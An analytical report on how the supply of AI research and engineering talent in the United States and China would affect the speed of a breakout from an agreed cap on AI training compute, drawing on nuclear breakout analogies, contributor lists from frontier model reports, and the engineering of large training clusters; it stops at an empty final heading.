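# AI research talent in the United States and China and the speed of a breakout from a limit on AI training

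## What breakout from a training limit means and where people come into it

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Several researchers have proposed one, usually as part of an agreement led by the United States and China, to slow the development of AI that they consider dangerous. A breakout is an attempt by either country to train AI beyond the limit, openly or in secret. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break the limit to having a working model trained beyond it. A longer breakout time gives the other country a better chance to notice and respond. Breakout time depends partly on chips and electricity, and partly on the people who design the training, run it and fix it when it fails.

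No such cap is in force in December 2026. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in a Hoover Institution working paper that he saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. They have since taken steps to cooperate on AI, but none of these limits training. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

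### The nuclear measure

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time means the time a country would need to make enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for one bomb. Analysts usually use a standard amount, which is 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The estimate assumes an "all-out effort", in the words of Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary who helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

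Iran shows how limits affect breakout time. Before an interim deal in 2013, it was running more than 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 deal held Iran to 5,060 centrifuges, a small stockpile and 3.67 percent enrichment, and the estimate rose to about twelve months. The deal did not specify that figure. As the Congressional Research Service has pointed out, it followed from the limits on machines and material. Similarly, under a compute cap, governments would agree on limits for chips and training runs, and breakout time would depend on what they had left in place.

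Nuclear breakout time measures capacity, not intent. From May 2019 Iran breached one limit after another, notifying the inspectors beforehand. By June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, yet the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. The measure also counts only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb. Former American officials thought that turning the material into a weapon could take about another year. Under a compute cap, breakout time lasts until there is a working model, so it includes the skilled work of design and testing.

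### What changes with AI

Each nuclear bomb needs its own uranium. The Arms Control Association argued that Iran would be unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb, and that planning for several would take longer and raise the odds of detection. A state breaking out of an AI training limit needs to succeed only once, because a trained model is a file and the state can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The state may also get started faster by copying code and models that others have published or that its spies have stolen.

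Skill also differs from a stockpile in that a treaty cannot remove it. Iran lengthened its breakout time by diluting or converting its 20 percent uranium, but the Arms Control Association conceded that restrictions "cannot undo" the country's nuclear knowledge. Engineers who have finished a large training run will still know how to do one the day after a treaty takes effect. It is harder to guess how much of that skill would survive five years without practice, on chips that had changed in the meantime.

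The stock of equipment may also grow while a treaty holds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals in which the leader is six months ahead and computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it catches up in 12 months. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own work within that time. Gan presents these figures as illustrative, and they rest on assumed rates. The equations for progress include computing power, the ability of existing models and the spread of ideas from the leader. They have no separate term for researchers, so Gan in effect assumes that a country with the chips also has the people to use them.

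### What goes into a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on a large body of examples and tasks. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend. The total amount of arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the total used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do, which is why proposed caps apply to it. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once to train a model about as capable as the best existing ones.

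A training run needs power for its chips. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. The run also needs data, meaning the text, images, code and practice tasks the model learns from, and methods, meaning the design of the model, the training procedure and the software that divides the work among the chips.

People put these together. Some of what they know is in papers and code that a newcomer can read. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work or working beside those who do it. This knowledge is hard to pass on in writing, so a state that steals the code may still lack it. For example, an engineer may be able to tell from a few odd readings that a run is about to fail, and know which of a dozen possible faults to check first.

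### One proposed cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building AI smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), or use more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing one. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

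These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the paper's count 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility, where it could keep running existing models.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well, because better methods do the same job with less computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. States would therefore ban or supervise work on:

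- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- training spread over many small sites
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways of making them

The prohibition on banned topics also covers teaching, funding and publishing, and inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed. Without such limits, AI could keep improving despite a cap on training. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expected better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a ceiling on training compute.

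Scher and colleagues calculated how fast a state that already had the chips could exceed the limit. They assumed H100s at 50 percent utilisation, meaning that a training run uses half of each chip's peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The last column below multiplies their figures by a hundred, for a model far beyond the limit.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
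|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |

With a large cluster, the computation itself takes days or weeks. Most of the breakout time would be spent freeing the chips from monitoring or building new sites, preparing data and code, testing at small scale, and getting thousands of machines to work together without constant failure. Skill also affects the computing time, since every figure in the table would double for a team that managed only 25 percent utilisation.

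The authors considered a harsher treaty. Dismantling the existing chips and the factories behind them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also cost the world the use of today's AI, and they decided against it. That choice makes people more important. Where the chips stay, a shortage of people able to use them is one of the few things left that could slow a breakout. (Scher and colleagues themselves use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. A working model beyond the cap is an earlier and easier end point.)

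### Kinds of breakout

The work a state would have to do to break the limit depends on how high the limit is. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, engineers in either country could break out by training a model much like ones they had trained before. In this known-recipe breakout, the team repeats existing methods at a larger scale than the treaty allows. In a beyond-frontier breakout, the state wants a model more capable than any that exists, so its team has to find out by experiment what works.

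A higher cap would push states towards the harder kind of breakout. Axios's *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Under the plan, as Gan summarises it, the two countries pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts. A leading country that broke that pause would have no finished model to imitate. In practice the two kinds of breakout overlap, because a known training method can fail in new ways at ten times the size.

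A state can also break out openly or covertly. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months' notice because the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This period does not include time to assemble a team. A determined government might ignore any notice period and start training in its declared data centres at once. Its rivals would probably know within days and could respond with sanctions or, under the draft's terms, with cyberattacks or strikes on the data centres.

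Training in secret allows more time before any response, but it limits the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. By the table's figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could cross the cap in under two weeks but would need more than three years for a run a hundred times the cap.

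The people a state needs, and how it can recruit them, depend on the kind of breakout. To repeat a known recipe, it mainly needs engineers who have run large clusters before, and published methods and AI tools can make up for some of a shortage. To go beyond the frontier, it also needs researchers who can judge which experiments to run on its chips, a skill that is harder to learn from published work. In an open breakout, a government can recruit publicly and move staff between companies, but foreign researchers have warning to leave, and the other country can forbid its own citizens to help. In a secret breakout, it cannot advertise. It has to take people it trusts from jobs where colleagues will notice their absence, and each person it adds increases the risk of a leak. A secret attempt to go beyond the frontier is therefore probably the hardest to staff, and an open repeat of a known recipe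 the easiest.

### The assessor's questions

Judging how far talent would slow a breakout requires answering five questions, in this order, for each country and each kind of breakout.

1. **What team does the run need?** The answer has to cover skills as well as headcount, since a hundred good theorists may be unable to keep a cluster running.
2. **Who is available?** Only people with the right experience count, and a covert project can draw on fewer of them than an open one.
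3. **Who could leave, and whom could a government bar?** A treaty crisis might send researchers home, trap them where they are or shut them out of their laboratories.
4. **What can AI replace?** AI agents already do part of the engineering, so a gap on paper may be smaller in practice.
5. **What delay results?** A shortage of people lengthens breakout time only if it lasts longer than the wait for chips, power and buildings.

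## What team a frontier training run needs

A training run goes through data preparation, small experiments, choosing a design, the main training, further training, and evaluation. Two reports describe these stages in enough detail to show who does what. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers the fourth generation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. *No Second Run* (2026), from the Chinese groups SII and Xinxu AI, covers a much smaller model, 801-30B. A newly formed team trained it in three months with help from AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

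Training a model takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Both models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so most of their weights are inactive for any given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the V4 models, has 49 billion active weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training run therefore took about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. 801-30B has 3 billion active weights and trained on 11.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of the limit. A state that wanted to exceed the limit by repeating a known recipe would need a team that could carry out a run like DeepSeek's.

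### The jobs at each stage

Data engineers start months before the main run. They write the programs that collect web pages, documents and code, and the filters that remove most of the low-quality material. For 801-30B, engineers built six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, which produced 1,053 separate subsets of data. Researchers then decide how much of each subset to use. DeepSeek's team removed mass-produced and templated web text, because training on too much of it can make a model worse.

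Meanwhile, other researchers run small experiments, ideally changing one thing at a time. The 801-30B team compared three ways of assigning optimizers, the rules that adjust the weights after each batch of data. After about 600 billion tokens, the best of the main alternatives scored roughly 48 on the team's benchmarks and the older method scored 45.6. The team ran each setting only once, so some of the gap could be chance. It also trained two pilot models, stopping them at one and three trillion tokens. At one trillion tokens, the average score was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team had changed data and settings together, so nobody can say how much each fix contributed. According to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary of a company podcast, OpenAI also made trial runs to reduce risk before training GPT-4.5, and the whole project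 took about two years.

The lead researchers use these results to choose the design and the settings. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and most of its parameters are in the 384 experts in each layer, six of which process any given token. DeepSeek gave it nearly the same settings as the smaller V4-Flash, but lowered the peak learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, from 0.00027 to 0.0002.

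During the main run, training engineers watch the measurements and infrastructure engineers keep the chips working together. Neither group can leave the run unattended. The 801-30B team went through more than 130 versions of its infrastructure code.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist learned from example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and rewards strengthen the behavior that worked. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Post-training needs researchers who understand reinforcement learning, engineers who build the practice tasks, and people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some of the research becomes routine with repetition. For a later model,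 described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company kept the same post-training methods and put its effort into automated pipelines that produce tasks and data.

Engineers evaluate saved copies of the model throughout training, and human testers try the model out. Raw test scores can mislead, since a model that scores lower today may improve more in post-training. The 801-30B team therefore briefly trained its saved copies further and judged them on the result.

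The hardest faults involve several of these groups at once. In one 801-30B pilot, two layers were sending far too many tokens to a few experts while the average across all layers looked normal. Another problem appeared in the training measurements but came from an infrastructure code change that interacted with the optimizer settings. *No Second Run* argues that no single team could have solved it, because the data, infrastructure, training and evaluation teams each had a different part of the evidence. A breakout team therefore needs at least a few people who understand the whole system.

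### What contributor lists show about team size

Technical reports usually end with a list of names, and some sort the names by role. Besides DeepSeek's, the most informative lists come from South Korea. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) divides contributors into core and other, and its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives its contributors' jobs. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits the team at the startup Upstage.

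| Model | People credited | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 318 | 270 research and engineering, 48 business and compliance |
| A.X K1 | 60 | 25 core, 35 other |
| Solar Open 2 | 52 | 39 core, 13 other |
| A.X K2 | 43 | 20 data engineering, 18 model engineering, 2 computing infrastructure, 3 business and compliance |

Other large developers' author lists reveal less about their teams. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists names alphabetically and includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the engineers. The report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists more than 90 names from A to H alone, according to the citation in *SpeedrunBench* (2026).

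A list of contributors overstates the number of people a run needs. It counts someone who fixed one filter the same as someone who worked on the model for a year. It can also include people who have left, as ten of DeepSeek's 270 researchers and engineers had by the time of the report. Eleven of Solar Open 2's 13 other contributors worked at universities. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, credits 12 people in partnerships and delivery. Adding up the roles can also count people twice, since *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists some names under several headings.

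A plain author list, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3 that *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reproduces in its references, doesn't show each person's role. At least eleven names on that list appear under business and compliance in the V4 report, so counting everyone on the V3 list as an engineer would include them.

The lists also leave people out. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia et al., 2026) thanks seven platform teams at the electronics company Xiaomi, including those for its data platform and machine-learning cloud, and others "not explicitly listed". DeepSeek thanked its testers but named only one. A company can borrow such people from its other teams, but a secret project would have to bring them in or do without them.

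Comparing author lists from several of a company's papers gives a better idea of its core team. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution found 356 authors across seven DeepSeek papers, 31 of whom appear on all seven. The total had grown from 223 in a year, while the group appearing on every paper stayed about the same size. SK Telecom shows similar continuity over a shorter time. Of the 25 core contributors to A.X K1 in January, 18 were listed again for A.X K2 in August, including both people credited with computing infrastructure.

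Still, appearing on every paper shows long service, which is only a rough sign of importance. The 31 may include people in supporting jobs, and they exclude any engineer who joined after the first paper, however brilliant.

### Which decisions need experience

How quickly people learn a job depends largely on how often they find out whether they were right. Someone who writes a data filter can test it the same afternoon and improve it dozens of times in a month. The same is true of running benchmarks, building practice tasks and running small experiments that someone else designed. A strong programmer with some machine learning experience could probably do useful work in any of these within a few months. The 801-30B team even turned some judgements people used to make by feel, such as which websites to collect, into measured tests that agents could run.

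A full run gives feedback much more slowly. It takes weeks or months and costs too much to repeat, so a person who leads one a year has seen only three after three years. This experience matters most for three decisions.

1. **How to scale up from small tests.** Researchers fit curves to small runs and extend them to predict a large one. *No Second Run* warns that minor choices in the fitting can change the prediction, and that small differences at test scale can become large ones over trillions of tokens. When the design, data and infrastructure all change at once, a test that could settle the question costs about as much as the run. Somebody then has to decide how far to trust the curve.
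2. **How to handle instability.** While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers ran into loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error. They went back to an earlier saved copy and continued from there, but the spikes returned. They traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make worse. One fix was to assign tokens using a slightly older version of the weights whenever a spike appeared. The other was to cap certain values inside the network. Both worked, and the company admits that it does not fully understand why.
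3. **When to restart.** A team can continue with a known flaw, go back a few hours or start again. The cost of a wrong answer depends on the cluster. On the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 12 days on 10,000 H100s and 117 days on 1,000. Abandoning it halfway would cost six days on the larger cluster and about two months on the smaller.

With enough chips, an inexperienced team can fail a few times and learn from it. A state training in secret on 1,000 chips has too few to do this, so it needs experienced people more than a state breaking out openly does.

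A frontier training run may not need many people. Fuli Luo, an author on DeepSeek-V3, later became the corresponding author of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash report, and a researcher who makes such a move can bring what one company learned to another. The 801-30B run suggests that a new team can also start quickly, although a "newly formed" team can have experienced members, and the model it trained was well below the draft limit.

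### Nuclear weapons and tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument that skill of this kind can hold back a weapons programme, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. Much of what a designer uses is explicit knowledge that a rival can copy or steal, such as physics, measurements, drawings and computer programs. But the programs simplify what happens in an explosion, so designers have to judge how far to trust them for a new design. They learned this over years from older colleagues and nuclear tests.

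The early history of nuclear weapons gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument some support. Designing the first bomb at Los Alamos took far more people than the planners had expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the design to the Soviet Union, which still did not test a copy until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war but did not test its own bomb until 1952. From this MacKenzie and Spinardi drew the hopeful conclusion that the skill could fade if states stopped designing and testing weapons and the last designers retired without training successors. A later government would then have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if it had the documents.

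The dates do not isolate the delay caused by missing skill, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. The same problem would arise with AI if a state were waiting for chips while it trained its staff.

If the argument carries over, a compute cap would slowly lengthen breakout time because experienced people would get out of practice. The draft agreement would still allow small runs, so engineers would keep many of the skills those runs teach, but they would lose practice in the decisions that come up only in large runs.

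The main objection is that AI developers publish much more than bomb designers ever did. The DeepSeek-V4 report gives the number of layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and both fixes for the loss spikes. Moonshot released six sets of engineering code with Kimi K3, including kernels and a library for spreading experts across chips, according to *Kimi K3*, a collection of research notes on the site Hugging Face. Code can be copied exactly, whereas a machinist following a drawing may still make a bad part. Published weights also let a state skip the hardest stage, training a model from scratch. *SLAI T-Rex* describes further training of all the weights of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. An AI team can also test its ideas on small models every day, while a weapons designer under a test ban cannot set off small bombs.

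Published material has gaps, however. The DeepSeek-V4 report has two paragraphs on how its training data was made. They name kinds of material, such as code, web pages and long documents, but nobody could rebuild the data from them. Reports also tend to describe what worked. In *No Second Run*, the typical waste of effort was reinvestigating a question the team had settled weeks earlier, because nobody connected the new symptom with the old cause. The team kept a shared record of failed ideas and why they failed, which a newcomer cannot download from a competitor. A published fix that nobody fully understands may also fail on a different design.

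For a state repeating a published recipe, the objection seems to me mostly right: 

it can copy the design, start from good code and avoid some of the worst mistakes. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument has more force when a state tries to go beyond the frontier, where there is no recipe to copy.

### A worked headcount

DeepSeek's 31 constant authors can stand for two different things. They may be roughly the whole team that a run needs, with most of the other 325 authors adding polish, products and side projects. Or they may be only the senior layer of a team that needs hundreds of others to do the work. The low and high cases below take one reading each. All three cases rest on these assumptions:

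- The state repeats a known recipe at about 10²⁵ FLOP, on chips its engineers already know, and everyone works full time.
- A senior person is someone who has made the main decisions in their area on an earlier run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- In the low case, the 31 are the whole team. It has prepared data and working code from the start, and six of its members are senior.
- In the middle case, each of the 31 needs two more people, which makes 93. Twelve are senior, so that the team can lose one or two.
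- In the high case, the run needs all 270 people whom DeepSeek-V4 credits with research and engineering, and the 31 constant authors are the senior ones.
- The split between jobs is a guess, since DeepSeek does not publish one.

| Job | Low (senior) | Middle (senior) | High (senior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 8 (1) | 26 (2) | 70 (4) |
| Small experiments, design and settings | 6 (2) | 14 (3) | 40 (8) |
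| Main run and infrastructure | 8 (2) | 22 (4) | 70 (10) |
| Post-training | 6 (1) | 22 (2) | 65 (6) |
| Evaluation | 3 (0) | 9 (1) | 25 (3) |
| **Total** | **31 (6)** | **93 (12)** | **270 (31)** |

Eight people for the main run are enough to put two on each of three daily shifts, with two in reserve. A.X K2 credits only two people with infrastructure, but a breakout team may have no cloud company to call when something fails. The breakout team has eight data engineers, compared with A.X K2's 20, because it starts with prepared data. Building the dataset itself would take another dozen people and bring the low case to 43. The totals exclude guards, buyers, testers and the staff who run the building and its power supply.

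The Korean lists make the low case believable, with about 40 engineers or core contributors on A.X K2 and Solar Open 2, though they don't show how much uncredited staff helped. The middle case is probably the safer guess for an open breakout, and DeepSeek has almost three times as many researchers and engineers as that case requires. A secret project would aim for the low case to limit leaks, but it would then depend heavily on its six senior members. If two of them refused to join or left halfway through, the team would lose a third of its experience, and on a small cluster one bad decision about a restart could delay the project by two months.

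## What infrastructure and accelerator-software engineers do, and what their absence costs

In the low case above, eight people carry out the main run and keep the cluster working. Some are infrastructure engineers, who maintain the machines and the network and handle recovery from failures. Others are accelerator-software engineers, who write and tune the programs that run on the chips. Without these engineers, a run usually takes longer, and on a very large cluster it may never finish.

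### How thousands of chips train one model

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change, combine their results and update the weights. Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, processed 16 million tokens per step for most of its training.

A model of that size does not fit on one chip. Its 405 billion weights fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several more numbers for every weight, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta therefore split the work over 16,384 H100s in three ways at once, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains:

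- Tensor parallelism divides each table of weights among the eight chips of a server, so that every chip does part of each multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, which pass their results along like an assembly line.
- Data parallelism runs 128 copies of this arrangement on different text. The copies combine their results in every step.

Multiplying 8 by 16 by 128 gives the 16,384 chips. For long documents, Meta also divided the text among chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers also have to spread the experts across chips. DeepSeek spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers.

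Chips that exchange results most often should sit closest together. In a later Meta cluster, a message between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Some groups of chips in a pipeline also sit idle at the start and end of each step. By the formula in Meta's report, with 16 groups and a batch cut into 32 pieces, the idle time is 15/32, or 47 percent, of the computing time. Giving each group four smaller blocks of layers from different parts of the model reduces the idle time to 12 percent.

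The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Free kernels exist for the common operations, but they can slow each other down. Engineers at the American start-up Reflection found that one kernel, which rescales numbers between layers, took up so much of each chip that network transfers had to wait. Switching to another kernel for the same operation cut the time per step by 10 percent, as Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026) report in *Beam Model Technical Report*.

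Engineers also have to save the state of the run regularly, in files called checkpoints, so that a failure does not lose weeks of work. For Reflection's model, Beam, each checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes. The team saved one every 250 steps, and a separate program wrote it to storage while training continued.

All the chips have to finish a step before the next can begin, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. Software then has to detect the fault, find the machine, swap in a spare, load the last checkpoint and resume training. Reflection kept two of the 18 servers in each rack as spares, and a repaired server had to pass a stress test of at least two hours before it could return.

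### The run-time formula

The time a run takes depends on five quantities:

T = C / (N × p × u × a)

C is the total arithmetic in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip and u is the utilisation. The last term, a, is the share of time the cluster spends on work that ends up in the final model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) notes that Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free training software, has long included a similar formula.

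A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 5 million seconds, or 58 days, on 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. That assumes the chips run at full speed without interruption, which no team achieves.

| Utilisation (u) | Share of time working (a) | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 152 days |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 181 days |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 305 days |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 362 days |

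Poor engineering has the same effect as losing chips. The team in the last row has 20,000 chips but gets as much done as the team in the first row would with 8,400. Most of the difference comes from utilisation. Slow code alone would add five months to the first team's time, while frequent breakdowns alone would add one.

The right value for p depends on the number format. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues' breakout times imply that each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, half its 8-bit peak. Meta got 4 × 10¹⁴ from each chip with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's engineers got 3.7 × 10¹⁴ when they trained DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers on 1,024 H100s, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). At Meta's speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000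 H100s would need 29 days to reach the draft limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the 12 days that Scher and colleagues give.

### What tuning the software gains

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The links between chips in a server carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The slower links particularly hurt a mixture-of-experts model, because its chips constantly send tokens to one another's experts. DeepSeek's engineers found that communication would take about as long as computation, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had alternated between the two.

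The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three main remedies. The engineers designed a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, in which each chip computes on one piece of data while it sends and receives another. They wrote their own communication kernels, partly in PTX, a language close to the chip's machine code, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers. They found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the products, which in one test led to errors of almost 2 percent, so they moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They first tested this method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and checked that the results stayed within 0.25 percent of those from 16-bit training.

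The main training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and the team never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. That works out to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each chip, about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek got close to Nvidia's later result for the same model on unrestricted H100s, even though DeepSeek's chips had slower links. The overall speed doesn't show how much each change contributed, and 8-bit arithmetic may have helped less than the theoretical doubling in speed suggests. Nvidia's engineers measured a 22 percent gain from 8-bit arithmetic on the newer GB200 chip.

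ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has measured the effect of tuning more directly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes two production runs on 9,600 Nvidia GPUs. Engineers started each run with a simple version of the code and improved it as training went on. Utilisation rose by a factor of 1.25 for a conventional model and 1.58 for a mixture of experts, for which less ready-made code existed. If the larger factor applied to the 152-day run in the table, that run would have taken 241 days at the speed of the first version of its code.

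Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, report a similar speedup on different hardware. Using custom kernels and a better way of dividing the optimizer's data, they sped up training by a factor of up to 1.71 on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips. They kept about 90 percent of the efficiency when they went from 384 chip units to 12,288. The paper has only four authors, all at one Intel laboratory, so a handful of specialists can make a large difference. However, they trained their biggest model on just 100 billion tokens, so they did not face the problems of a run lasting months. Much of this tuning is also specific to Intel chips, and a team would have to redo it for Chinese ones.

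### What failures cost

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and hardware caused or probably caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

That result took years of work. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 GPUs, it had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks and lost 56 percent of the time to failures, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). By 2026, a regular Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs was working 95 to 97 percent of the time. The machines had also become more reliable. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on that job, compared with 3.8 calculated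 from the Llama 3 figures.

Automation handles most failures, but engineers have to build it first. ByteDance's recovery system, which kept one run working up to 97 percent of the time for three months, has about 40,000 lines of code. AI agents can probably write a good part of such a system today, but they would still need someone to decide what it should do. For example, ByteDance's engineers chose to remove a whole group of about eight machines when they suspected a fault in one or two, because searching for the faulty ones would leave thousands of chips idle.

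The faults that cause long delays are those that produce no error message. A chip may occasionally return wrong numbers, which spread to all the other chips the next time they exchange results. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions of this kind came from seven machines, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Engineers identified the machine that held them and tested it. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find such a chip, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70 percent of these chips.

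Faulty parts can also slow a run without stopping it. Because all the chips work in step, one slow connection delays all of them. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026).

All this becomes harder as the cluster grows. If each network link fails once in five years, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a link failure about every 26 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures of all kinds at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting all the chips together took 10 minutes, even with spare machines ready, so the cluster spent only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, training. They then wrote software that lets one copy of the model fail and rejoin while the other copies continue. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

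The 18-minute figure may be specific to that cluster. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and with eight GPUs to a server, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and the old method would still work 80 percent of the time. When a job hangs, standard communication software doesn't report it for 30 or 60 minutes, according to Wan and colleagues. At either failure rate, an inexperienced team that relied on those defaults on a cluster of 100,000 chips could make very little progress.

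### How a new lab fared

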